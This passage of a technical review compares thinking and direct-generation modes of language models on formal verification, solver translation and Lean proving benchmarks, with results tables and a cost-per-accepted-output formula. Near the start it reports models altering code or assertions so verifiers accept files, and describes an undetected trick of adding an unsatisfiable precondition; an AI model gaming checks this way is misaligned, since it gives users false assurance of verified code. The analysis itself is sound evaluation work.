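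| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 32% | 49% → 47% | 37% → 30% | 44% → 29% |
| GLM-4.6 | 12% → 18% | 20% → 31% | 15% → 17% | 13% → 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% → 9% | 51% → 20% | 27% → 6% | 46% → 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 22% | 73% → 18% | 47% → 15% | 71% → 18% |

Xu and colleagues' claim that thinking models are more faithful holds for three pairs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6 altered more files with thinking on, in both groups of programs.

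The accepted files matter more to a user, and the altered share of those was usually lower with thinking. That share can fall even when the model gets altered files accepted more often. On the newer programs, Frama-C accepted an altered file from DeepSeek-V3.1 in 1.2% of direct attempts and 2.4% of attempts with thinking. The altered share of accepted files fell by half because accepted files without alterations rose faster, from 2.9% to 13.6% of attempts.

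The test compares code and assertions, so it would miss some tricks. For example, a model could add a precondition to the main function that can never hold, such as requiring a number to be both positive and negative. The code and the assertions would stay the same, but every assertion in that function would become provable because no run satisfies the precondition. A stricter test would also check the assumptions that the model adds.

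### A circuit benchmark and a Rust benchmark that disagree

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) contains another real comparison of modes, on a task called reactive synthesis. The model receives a logical description of how a circuit must respond to its inputs over time and writes the circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker then tests whether every possible run of the circuit meets the description. One problem describes a detector whose output may switch on only after each of its 27 clients has sent a signal since the output was last on. Some descriptions are impossible to meet, and for those the model must supply a strategy for choosing inputs that would make any circuit violate the description.

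With no reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved 123 of 1,586 problems from an annual competition. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 1,392 without any feedback from the checker. The best conventional tool in the 2025 competition solved 1,297. Across the settings that allow reasoning, each doubling of the reasoning tokens added roughly the same number of solved problems.

The difference is much larger than any in the C benchmark, perhaps because the model has to invent a design here, whereas annotating a program means explaining a design that already exists. The result is strong evidence that thinking helps a model find something a checker will accept, but weaker evidence that it helps with loop invariants in particular.

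Xie and Wang (2026) found the opposite in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, where they ran the hybrid model Qwen3-8B with and without thinking. They started with 150 programs verified in Verus, a tool for Rust that translates programs and their annotations into constraints for Z3. They used language models to expand Z3's proofs into readable steps and added these to the programs. They then deleted some of the steps and asked each model to restore them.

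Qwen3-8B did better with thinking off in all six categories. When all the loop invariants were missing, it scored 26.9 without thinking and 10.0 with it. The difference was much smaller for assertions (13.7 and 11.5) and for lemmas, which are separately proved helper statements (23.6 and 22.4). In the other three categories, steps were missing from the beginning, middle or end of the proof. Direct generation led by 11 points when the missing steps were at the beginning, and by less than 2 when they were in the middle or at the end.

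Verus checked only the syntax of the annotations, and GPT-5 mini judged whether their meaning was right, so these scores do not count verified programs. An answer earned full credit if both were right, half if only the meaning was right and a quarter if only the syntax was. A model that always wrote syntactically valid but wrong annotations would therefore score 25, close to what Qwen3-8B scored on invariants without thinking. Much of its lead on invariants could come from fewer syntax errors, which would not help a wrong annotation pass a verifier.

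Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, may also have put thinking at a disadvantage in the main results. Qwen's documentation advises against it when thinking is on, because it can lead to worse answers and endless repetition.

Xie and Wang offer a different explanation. They read traces from failed attempts and found that the model often began with a sensible plan, then added unnecessary conditions, changed the statements slightly or used lemmas that do not exist. Thinking could plausibly do harm in this way, but failed traces alone can't show how often this happens or whether it also happens in successful traces.

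### More effort, and prompts that ask for reasoning

Other studies vary the amount of reasoning without turning it off. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at low and medium effort on 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model had to restore invariants and assertions that the benchmark's creators had removed. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 54.1% of programs at low effort and 54.6% at medium effort, a difference of about four programs. With up to 15 rounds of error messages and corrections, the difference grew to 3.6 percentage points.

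The model reasons at both settings, so we can't infer much about direct generation from that small difference. On the circuit benchmark, the same model showed an enormous difference between no reasoning and a lot of it. Low effort may already provide most of the reasoning needed for a single attempt at a Dafny program.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) also varied reasoning effort, on 700 Java programs. The model writes a specification of what each program does, and the verifier OpenJML checks whether the program meets it. The task gives the model no assertion to prove. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 8.6% of programs at low effort, 10.0% at the default setting and 10.6% at high effort.

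A model can make this task easier by specifying very little, so Le-Cong and colleagues also measured completeness. They introduced faults into each program and counted how many faulty versions violated the specification. They credit high effort with raising o3-mini's completeness from 83.5% to 97.2%. But it was 94.1% at low effort, so completeness did not rise steadily with effort.

The same study compares ordinary open models with versions trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen32B succeeded on 5.9% of programs and Qwen2.5-32B on 6.2%. The Llama-based reasoning model succeeded on 4.0%, compared with 10.1% for Llama3-70B. The models in each pair were trained differently, and all had a limit of 2,048 tokens. That limit may well have cut off some traces before the specification was complete, although Le-Cong and colleagues considered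 it sufficient because the programs are small. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B used about as many tokens on average as this limit allows, even in the easier part of the C benchmark.

Prompting models to reason step by step had mixed results. In the Java study, it raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 15.5% to 16.2%, left GPT-4o's at 13.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 14.7% to 14.2%. Wei and colleagues found a clearer drop with GPT-5.2, which had to supply one invariant for each of 866 C programs. The verifier confirmed 710 of its invariants with the ordinary prompt and 639 with the prompt that asked for reasoning.

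The main aim of these experiments was to speed up a verifier that can often find invariants by itself, and the measured times included the model's writing time. With a 60-second limit, average solving time rose from 22 to 33 seconds when the prompt asked for reasoning, so delay may explain part of the loss. The experiments also tested an instruction in the prompt rather than a mode the model learned in training, so they are weak evidence against thinking.

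### Strong results without a direct-generation control

Some of the best-known successes of reasoning models on loop invariants come from studies that did not also test direct generation. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, paired three OpenAI reasoning models with Z3 on Code2Inv, a set of 133 small C programs. All three models eventually solved every program. On the first attempt, o1 solved 133, o1-mini 128 and o3-mini 95. An earlier system built on GPT-4 had solved 107.

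Bharti and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the choice of reasoning models. But the GPT-4 system was older and used different verification tools and a different procedure. To test the claim, they would have had to run a model without extended reasoning in their own setup. The benchmark is also too easy to separate strong models, since o1 solved all of it at once.

Li and colleagues did run reasoning and ordinary models in the same setup, on 460 C programs with five runs each, and got the opposite result. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini found a sufficient invariant on its first attempt in 700 of 2,300 runs, compared with 1,259 for GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode. But o4-mini is also a different, smaller and cheaper model, so this gap, like o1's perfect score, can't be attributed to thinking.

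Differences between models can outweigh the effect of thinking. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents, which call a model repeatedly and let it use tools, on 849 verification tasks from Rust systems projects. With the same agent design, the success rate ranged from 17% for o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5. The average cost per task was $0.80 for o4-mini and $13.70 for Claude Opus 4.5.

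## Does thinking help a model translate a problem into a solver's language?

Thinking often helps models translate problems, but less reliably than it helps them write proofs or annotate programs. On optimization problems, thinking models did better than direct-generation models on the hard benchmarks and worse on the easy ones. On a logic textbook, thinking led some models to write many more Lean files that compiled, but most of the compiled files still didn't match the intended meaning. Many of these comparisons are also between different models, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons on C programs.

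### How an accepted translation can be wrong

Amonkar and colleagues include a trip-planning problem that shows what can go wrong. A traveler has seven days and wants to spend four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, with a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The only direct flights connect Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn. The stays add up to nine days but fit into seven because each travel day counts toward both cities. The solution is Madrid on days 1–4, Dublin on days 4–6 and Tallinn on days 6–7.

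Suppose the model's program puts the traveler in exactly one city each day. The stays total nine days but the trip lasts seven, so the solver reports that no solution exists, and the model can try again. Suppose instead that the program counts each travel day toward both cities but omits the list of flights. The solver may return Dublin on days 1–3, Madrid on days 3–6 and Tallinn on days 6–7. This plan meets every constraint in the program, but it needs a flight from Madrid to Tallinn that doesn't exist.

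Optimization benchmarks usually try to catch such mistakes by comparing the solver's best value with a known answer, but this can miss a bad translation. *CALM Before the STORM* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that must move 25 tons of cargo as cheaply as possible. Trucks can carry 10 tons at $100 a ton, airplanes 20 tons at $120 and ships 30 tons at $130, and the company may not use both trucks and ships. The best plan sends 10 tons by truck and 15 by air, for $2,800. A program that omits the rule about trucks and ships also returns $2,800, because ships are too expensive to use, so it would count as correct. If ships cost $110 a ton, the same program would return a plan that uses both trucks and ships.

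One remedy is to run each program on several sets of data. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) collected 164 combinatorial problems for *DCP-Bench-Open*, 23 of which have more than one set of data. Accuracy fell significantly when they required programs to work on data that the model had not seen. They also had to correct a few problem descriptions that left out necessary details and a few reference solutions that imposed constraints missing from the description.

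When a problem has many valid answers and asks for any one of them, another remedy is to test the generated program's answer against the constraints of a correct reference model. Singirikonda, Kadıoğlu and Uppuluri (2025) can do this in *TEXT2ZINC* because they paired each of their 110 problems with a reference model written in MiniZinc, a modeling language that works with many different solvers. Someone must still translate each problem correctly beforehand.

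Translation into Lean carries the same risk, because the kernel doesn't check whether a definition means what the textbook intended. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a logic textbook into Lean and human experts review the results. One of the book's rules lets a logician conclude that a statement holds for everything if it holds for y, provided that y is arbitrary. This condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the definition, even though without the condition the rule lets one derive "if y is even, then everything is even" from "if y is even, then y is even". The mistake was discovered only when an agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and an expert traced the failure to the definition.

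### Answering outright or writing a program

Amonkar and colleagues compared how well six models solved problems by answering directly and by writing code, either in ordinary Python or for Z3. Four were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini at high effort and GPT-5), and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). The researchers used 100 problems from each of four sets: calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic-grid puzzles.

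Writing code did worse in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and problem set, and in 4 of the 8 combinations for the other two models. Those counts add up to 16 of 24, but the total in the abstract is 15 of 24. In the body of the paper, 15 of 24 is the number of combinations in which Python beat Z3, so that figure may be in the abstract by mistake. The total is worth checking in the latest version before quoting it.

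Both counts compare solving with formalizing, so they don't measure whether thinking improves formalizing. Suppose thinking raised a model's score from 30% to 80% when it solved problems itself, and from 35% to 60% when it wrote code for a solver. Writing code would score higher than solving only without thinking, even though thinking raised the code score by 25 points. Formalizing may therefore lose more often among reasoning models simply because thinking helps more with solving.

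The study's closest comparison for the effect of thinking on translation is between the programs that R1 and V3 wrote. Amonkar and colleagues mention this pair only once, observing that the better solver is often also the better formalizer, "even when comparing" these two. This suggests that R1 wrote better programs than V3, but it doesn't show by how much or on which problems. V3 also was not strictly generating directly, because the prompt asked it to reason before writing code.

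Harder problems reduce a model's success at translation about as much as its success at solving. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the 20% of problems with the most constraints as on the 20% with the fewest. Amonkar and colleagues had reason to expect a smaller drop, because a translation grows only in proportion to the length of the problem, whereas the number of candidate solutions can grow exponentially.

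When a program crashed or found no solution, the researchers could return the message to the model and let it rewrite the program up to five times. This removed most of the crashes and no-solution cases, but it didn't help with programs that returned a wrong plan. The researchers examined 80 of the failures from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand. Most of them, including 95% of Qwen3's, involved a constraint that the program stated wrongly. Missing constraints were much less common. Amonkar and colleagues partly blame reasoning traces in which the model tries to solve the problem instead of describing it.

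The same question arises in classical planning, where the language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). The model describes each action by what must be true before it and what changes after it, and a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the description of "pick up a block" omits the condition that nothing may be on top of the block, the planner can return a plan that fits the description but is physically impossible. Amonkar and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models did much better by writing a formal description than by producing the plan themselves. Most of that work predates reasoning models. For reasoning models, they cite one comparison of the two approaches in classical planning, by Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), and consider its findings indecisive.

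### Easy and hard optimization problems

Tang and colleagues report results on five optimization benchmarks. NL4OPT and MAMO-Easy contain simple textbook-style problems, MAMO-Complex has undergraduate-level problems, IndustryOR draws on real industrial cases, and OptMath has difficult mathematical optimization problems. A program counts as correct if its best value is close enough to the known answer.

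The table gives the percentage correct for V3 and R1, which both have 671 billion parameters, and for three versions of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The first is the original, the second was trained on direct answers, and the third, which Tang and colleagues call STORM, was trained in a way that kept its reasoning.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, trained on direct answers | STORM |
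|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 95.9 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| MAMO-Easy | 88.3 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| MAMO-Complex | 51.1 | 69.1 | 46.5 | 40.5 | 70.3 |
| IndustryOR | 37.0 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 50.0 |
| OptMath | 32.6 | 50.6 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 44.5 |
| Average | 61.0 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 68.9 |

V3 beat R1 by more than 9 points on both easy benchmarks, and R1 beat V3 by 15 to 18 points on the other three. Another large thinking model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, also scored well below V3 on NL4OPT (75.8%) and MAMO-Easy (77.2%), but well above it on IndustryOR (53.2%) and OptMath (49.6%).

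However, V3 and R1 were not tested under the same conditions. Tang and colleagues copied V3's scores from earlier papers and ran R1 themselves, letting it execute code up to four times per attempt and read the output before answering. This should have helped R1, so it can't explain why R1 did worse on the easy benchmarks, but it might explain some of R1's lead on the hard ones.

The problems also differed, because Tang and colleagues drew their own test sets at random. Their NL4OPT test set has only 30 problems, so R1's deficit of 9.3 points is fewer than three problems and could easily be chance. The MAMO-Easy deficit is about the same size but was measured on 100 problems, so chance is a less likely explanation.

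The experiment with Qwen3-4B avoids most of these difficulties, since every version started from the same weights and was scored on the same test. Tang and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 optimization problems paired with finished solutions, without reasoning traces. Its scores rose by 7 points on NL4OPT and 15 on MAMO-Easy, but fell by 6 points on MAMO-Complex, 19 on IndustryOR, and from 33.1% to 6.6% on OptMath.

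Tang and colleagues suggest that the training replaced the model's habit of reasoning in many steps with a rigid style of generation that works only for simple problems. This is plausible and matches the pattern for V3 and R1, but the training also taught the model whatever was typical of those 3,000 problems and solutions, including any errors and conventions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to train another copy of the model on the same problems with reasoning traces included.

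STORM, a model that reasons before and between pieces of code, shows that thinking does not have to lower accuracy on easy problems. It did about as well on the two easy benchmarks as the version trained on direct answers, and far better on the three hard ones. To train it, Tang and colleagues collected 112 traces in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inserted short hints wherever the reasoning went wrong. Training on these traces raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.9%.

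STORM also had the advantage of training on problems from the same benchmarks, though not the ones in the test. For MAMO-Easy, 550 of the 650 problems went into the training sets and 100 into the test set. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the style of each benchmark. If so, the original model's low scores on easy problems may partly reflect behavior that training could correct without removing the reasoning, such as calculating by hand when a solver was available.

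### Logic problems in three languages

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*. They tested four thinking models and six ordinary ones on 66 sets of reasoning problems. Each model answered in words, in Python, and in code for Z3 and python-constraint, a small library for constraint problems. If code failed to run, the model could revise it up to three times.

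The thinking models did better on most tasks, particularly those that require finding a general rule from examples. But the smallest thinking model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did significantly worse than similar non-thinking models at writing code for python-constraint.

Jiang and colleagues give full results for the thinking model QwQ-32B and the ordinary model GPT-4o. The table shows averages over all tasks, as percentages. The third and fifth columns give the share of programs that ran.

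| Format | QwQ-32B, correct | QwQ-32B, ran | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.0 | – | 66.7 | – |
| Python | 68.6 | 85.1 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
| Z3 | 61.9 | 79.4 | 54.5 | 87.4 |
| python-constraint | 65.1 | 82.2 | 52.8 | 84.0 |

QwQ-32B wrote fewer programs that ran than GPT-4o but got more correct answers, so a user who looked only at whether the code ran would have chosen the less accurate model. Dividing the averages suggests that roughly 78% of QwQ-32B's working Z3 programs led to the right answer, compared with 62% of GPT-4o's.

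Both models also did best when they answered in words, consistent with Amonkar and colleagues' findings. On average, QwQ-32B lost more by switching from words to Python than GPT-4o did, although Jiang and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as an exception to this pattern.

Difficulty had roughly the opposite effect to the one it had on optimization problems. The tasks include BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection that is now fairly easy for strong models, and its much harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. With Z3, QwQ-32B beat GPT-4o on 18 of 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and tied on one. On 22 BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks, each model won 11.

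QwQ-32B lost to GPT-4o by wide margins on some of the harder tasks. On one that requires tracking objects through a long series of swaps, QwQ-32B was right 41.5% of the time and GPT-4o 29.5% when they answered in words. When they wrote Python, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell to 0.5% and GPT-4o's rose to 59%. Only 2% of QwQ-32B's programs ran.

The model failed to write runnable Python 98% of the time, but it could solve the problem in words, so it presumably understood it. Truncation is a more likely cause of the failures, because each answer, including the trace, was limited to 16,000 tokens. The setup also used greedy decoding, which Qwen advises against for Qwen3 with thinking on. The results on the hard tasks may therefore reflect these settings more than the effect of thinking on translation.

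The choice of language mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o writing Python did slightly better than QwQ-32B writing for Z3. Without worked examples in the prompt, Michailidis and colleagues found a best accuracy of 75% with Python-based modeling tools and 57.3% with MiniZinc, which has its own syntax. Training data contains far more Python than MiniZinc, so a model can lose accuracy simply because it has had less training in a language. The results of comparing thinking with direct generation in one language may therefore not hold in another.

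Michailidis and colleagues also tried reasoning models as one of several ways to use more computation on a problem. Others included showing the model similar solved problems, asking it to check its own program, and sampling several programs and taking a majority vote. For the vote, they solved every program and kept the first one that gave the most common solution. Voting partly makes up for a solver that accepts mistranslations, as long as different attempts go wrong in different ways. If most attempts misread the same sentence, the vote selects the misreading. Accuracy with these methods reached 91%, but that figure doesn't show how much thinking contributed.

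In TEXT2ZINC, Singirikonda and colleagues tested prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning alongside other prompting methods. One alternative had the model first build a knowledge graph, which links each variable to the constraints that apply to it. They conclude that language models are "not yet a push-button technology" for this work. Like the prompts tested on loop invariants, theirs vary an instruction rather than a trained thinking mode, so the results are only indirect evidence about thinking.

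### Lean files that compile and Lean files that are right

The cleanest comparison of the two modes comes from Feng and colleagues, who ran several models with and without thinking on 327 definitions, theorems and examples from Jean Gallier's textbook *Logic for Computer Science*. For each item, the model received the text, the Lean code for everything the item depends on, and a template with the required names, and then had to write the Lean version.

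Feng and colleagues scored each file in two ways. First, Lean had to compile it. Second, a program compared each definition and theorem statement with a version that human experts had reviewed, and accepted the file only if Lean could show that each pair was equivalent, either by unfolding definitions or with an automatic tactic. A correct translation can fail this second test if it is phrased so differently that Lean can't show the equivalence, so the scores probably understate how often the models were right.

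The next table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with direct generation first and thinking second. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Compiled | Correct | Correct among those compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 41.0 → 40.2 | 13.9 → 14.1 | 34 → 35 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.8 → 70.2 | 10.3 → 17.6 | 25 → 25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6 → 37.6 | 9.0 → 10.7 | 24 → 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.4 → 66.9 | 15.0 → 17.9 | 26 → 27 |

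All four models did at least slightly better with thinking, as did GPT-5.4, which rose from 15.4% to 16.3%. Only GLM-5.2 improved by a wide margin, and the gains for GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 are within the variation between runs.

Thinking helped GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly by increasing the number of their files that compiled. Their files that compiled were hardly more likely to be correct with thinking than without it. Kimi K2.5's files compiled just as often in both modes, but more of them were correct with thinking.

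Compiling is a poor measure of success here. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could compile and revise its work over up to 20 turns, 98.5% of its files compiled, far more than with thinking alone, but only 18.0% were correct, which was almost no change.

The QwQ-32B and GPT-4o results showed the opposite pattern, with fewer working programs but more correct answers among them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in language, task and models. Together they show that how often programs run or compile can change independently of how often they are correct.

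One way Feng and colleagues made the task harder was to add related but unnecessary definitions to the Lean code, which increased its average length from about 360 lines to 1,380. On this longer code, thinking raised the score of Kimi K2.5 from 7.0% to 11.0%, of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.1% to 16.2% and of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12.8% to 15.6%. GLM-5's score fell from 10.7% to 4.3% with thinking, and the share of its files that compiled fell by half. Truncation may have caused the drop, since the trace and the answer shared a limit of 32,768 tokens, but Kimi K2.5 improved under the same limit. Each figure comes from a single run.

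Second, they asked models to translate a whole subsection at a time. Almost every attempt failed, with or without thinking. Of 116 subsections, Kimi K2.5 translated 3 correctly without thinking and 8 with it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3 to 5, GLM-5 stayed at 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 6 to 3. These counts are too small for the differences to mean much.

### Results by task and difficulty

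The scores in the table below are percentages of problems translated correctly, with direct generation first, unless the entry gives numbers of tasks or subsections.

| Task | Direct generation and thinking | Difficulty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, trips and puzzles | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed | Apparently thinking, by an unstated margin |
| Optimization, NL4OPT | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | Direct (95.9, 86.6) |
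| Optimization, MAMO-Easy | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | Direct (88.3, 78.8) |
| Optimization, MAMO-Complex | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Medium | Thinking (51.1, 69.1) |
| Optimization, IndustryOR | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | Thinking (37.0, 52.5) |
| Optimization, OptMath | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | Thinking (32.6, 50.6) |
| Optimization, NL4OPT and MAMO-Easy | Qwen3-4B trained on direct answers, and the original | Easy | Direct (92.9, 85.8 and 88.7, 73.8) |
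| Optimization, OptMath | Qwen3-4B trained on direct answers, and the original | Hard | Thinking (6.6, 33.1) |
| Logic problems in Z3, BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-4o and QwQ-32B | Easier | Thinking (8 tasks, 18 tasks, 1 tie) |
| Logic problems in Z3, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | GPT-4o and QwQ-32B | Hard | Neither (11 tasks each) |
| Lean, single textbook items | Five models in both modes | Hard | Thinking, by 0.2 to 7.3 points |
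| Lean, items with unnecessary definitions added | Four models in both modes | Harder | Thinking for three, direct for GLM-5 |
| Lean, whole subsections | Four models in both modes | Hardest | Thinking for two, direct for one, one tie |

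## Which mode wins when both get the same compute?

The better mode depends mostly on the budget and on how often the model succeeds directly. For some models, several direct attempts solve more problems than one attempt with thinking and use no more tokens. With much larger budgets, thinking solves more problems for DeepSeek's Lean provers, because direct attempts keep solving the same easy ones. A user with a reliable checker can often do better than either mode alone by trying direct generation first and using thinking only on the problems that remain.

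### A reasoning model that did as well without its trace

The best-known evidence for direct generation comes from Ma and colleagues. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. In one condition, the model wrote its usual reasoning trace before answering. In the other, the thinking block was prefilled and the model went straight to its answer. They also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but was not trained on reasoning traces.

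On miniF2F and ProofNet, with Lean as the checker, the two modes did about equally well at every number of attempts from 1 to 32. Direct generation used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Both modes did much better than the ordinary Qwen model, so training on R1's output apparently improved the model's Lean proofs even when it wrote no reasoning trace.

Ma and colleagues also calculated what direct generation needed to match a single attempt with thinking:

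| Benchmark | Mode | Solved | Total tokens | Latency (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Thinking | 34.8% | 743,956 | 7,767 |
| | Direct | 36.4% | 190,349 | 1,200 |
| ProofNet | Thinking | 5.5% | 604,507 | 10,178 |
| | Direct | 6.9% | 145,921 | 1,413 |

Latency here is the length of the longest generation in tokens, so it excludes the time Lean takes to check the proofs. Most of the roughly sevenfold reduction must come from shorter output, although Ma and colleagues present it as a benefit of running direct attempts in parallel. Direct generation already matched thinking on the first attempt, and 190,349 tokens spread over miniF2F's 244 problems is only 780 each, about the length of one direct attempt.

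One sample from Ma and colleagues suggests why the trace made so little difference. The task, from ProofNet, is to prove that in a finite group some power of any element a equals the identity. With thinking, the model wrote 1,913 tokens. Its trace goes over the textbook argument (the powers of a must eventually repeat) several times and doesn't discuss Lean. The proof then uses a lemma from Lean's library, pow_card_eq_one, from which the result follows immediately. The direct answer used the same lemma and took 163 tokens. If the model's main difficulty is knowing Lean and its library, a trace about the mathematics won't help much. Ma and colleagues leave the result on these two benchmarks as an open question.

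The model's low scores also limit what we can conclude from the result. It solved about 35% of miniF2F on its first attempt, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's 7B prover using direct generation. It solved so few ProofNet problems that a real difference between the modes would be hard to detect. Ma and colleagues tried two smaller models on competition mathematics but tested only this one reasoning model on Lean.

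On the other benchmarks, which cover mathematics and programming, direct generation usually trailed thinking on the first attempt but caught up with more attempts. To compare the modes at similar token counts, the researchers measured the average length of direct answers and cut thinking off slightly below it. If the model was still in its trace, they closed the thinking block and made it answer. On AMC 2023, a US mathematics competition, direct generation scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9% with about 700 tokens. That comparison disadvantages thinking, because a model that normally writes thousands of tokens had to answer partway through. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead on the first attempt, and direct generation was ahead from the second attempt on. The Lean results don't have this problem, since both modes could finish.

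The same experiments show how much a checker helps direct generation. On AIME 2025 with a limit of 3,500 tokens, direct generation beat extended reasoning by 53.7% to 40.0% when one correct answer among the samples was enough. With majority voting, it led by only 33.3% to 30.0%.

### Provers trained for Lean

Later work on specialized provers confirms only part of this. Thinking helps them when both modes get the same number of attempts. *EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in both modes with 32 attempts per problem. Thinking raised the share of problems solved from 75.8% to 84.4% on miniF2F and from 24.7% to 28.5% on ProofNet, but it used roughly 25 to 30 times as many tokens.

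When both modes get the same small token budget, direct generation wins. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7B prover solved 63.1% of miniF2F in eight direct attempts, which used about 3,500 tokens per problem. A single attempt with thinking solved 58.6% and used about 4,500. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) tested the same prover and benchmark at roughly matched token counts and found that an ensemble of direct attempts was competitive with thinking and often better.

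Thinking overtakes direct generation as the budget grows. With thinking, the 7B prover needed 16 attempts, or about 72,000 tokens per problem, to solve 73.0% of miniF2F. With direct generation, it needed 1,024 attempts, or about 454,000 tokens per problem, to reach 73.2%. Thinking was clearly ahead at 144,000 tokens per problem, enough for 32 attempts with thinking, so the crossover must lie between 4,500 and 144,000 tokens, probably well below the upper end.

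Tokens are only a rough measure of compute. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* points out that one long generation takes more computation than several short ones with the same total length. The model has to take all the earlier text into account for each new token. It also has to generate a long trace in order, whereas several short attempts can run in parallel. When both modes get the same number of tokens, thinking therefore uses somewhat more computation than direct generation and takes much longer.

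Outside formal proof, *AdaptThink* (2025) tested the same idea with a completely empty thinking block and found that thinking helped notably only on hard problems. On simple ones, direct answers could be more accurate and use less compute. However, the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes start reasoning again after an empty block.

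### The cost of one accepted output

For a single problem, we can work out which mode is cheaper. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore define the cost of solving a problem as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. With a checker, each attempt costs g to generate and c to check, so the expected cost of an accepted output is

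(g + c) / p.

Write D for direct generation and T for thinking. Thinking is cheaper when

p_T / p_D > (g_T + c) / (g_D + c).

Thinking wins only if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the compute per attempt. If checking uses no compute, the second factor is the ratio of the two modes' generation compute, often ten or more. As checking uses more compute, that factor falls toward 1, until even a small improvement in the success rate is enough for thinking to win.

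Suppose a direct attempt costs 1 cent and works 20% of the time, while an attempt with thinking costs 10 cents and works 50% of the time. The expected cost of an accepted output is then:

| Cost of one check | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| 5 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 20 cents | 105 cents | 60 cents |

The modes break even when a check costs (g_T·p_D − g_D·p_T) / (p_T − p_D), which is 5 cents here. If thinking has the higher success rate and this expression is negative, thinking is cheaper even when checks are free.

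For Lean proofs of competition problems, c is close to zero. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that the time Lean takes to check a proof is negligible compared with the time the model takes to write it. Program verifiers can be slower, especially when they fail, because a solver that can't prove an obligation may run until its time limit. This favors the mode that fails less often, usually thinking. Each attempt also uses a fixed amount of compute to read the prompt, which has the same effect in the formula as a slower check.

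A human reviewer, by contrast, normally reads only the outputs that the checker has accepted, so the relevant measure is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. In Feng and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of the GLM-5.2 translations that compiled were correct in each mode, so a reviewer would have to read about four to find a correct one. When checking takes a lot of effort, this favors thinking only if the effort is spent on outputs that thinking would have prevented.

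### Why average success rates mislead

The formula applies to a single problem, not to a benchmark's average success rate. Xu and colleagues report the token counts needed to try it with an average for Qwen3-32B's annotations of C programs. The success rates below exclude altered files.

| | Older, direct | Older, thinking | Newer, direct | Newer, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 208 | 2,045 | 169 | 3,837 |
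| Success rate per attempt | 6.33% | 27.44% | 0.29% | 7.44% |
| Tokens per accepted file | 3,280 | 7,450 | 58,000 | 52,000 |
| Programs solved in 32 attempts | 25.19% | 73.33% | 5.28% | 34.72% |

On the older programs, direct generation looks more efficient, using less than half as many tokens per accepted file as thinking. But by the break-even formula, thinking would be more efficient if each check took as much compute as generating about 340 tokens, or 3.4 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

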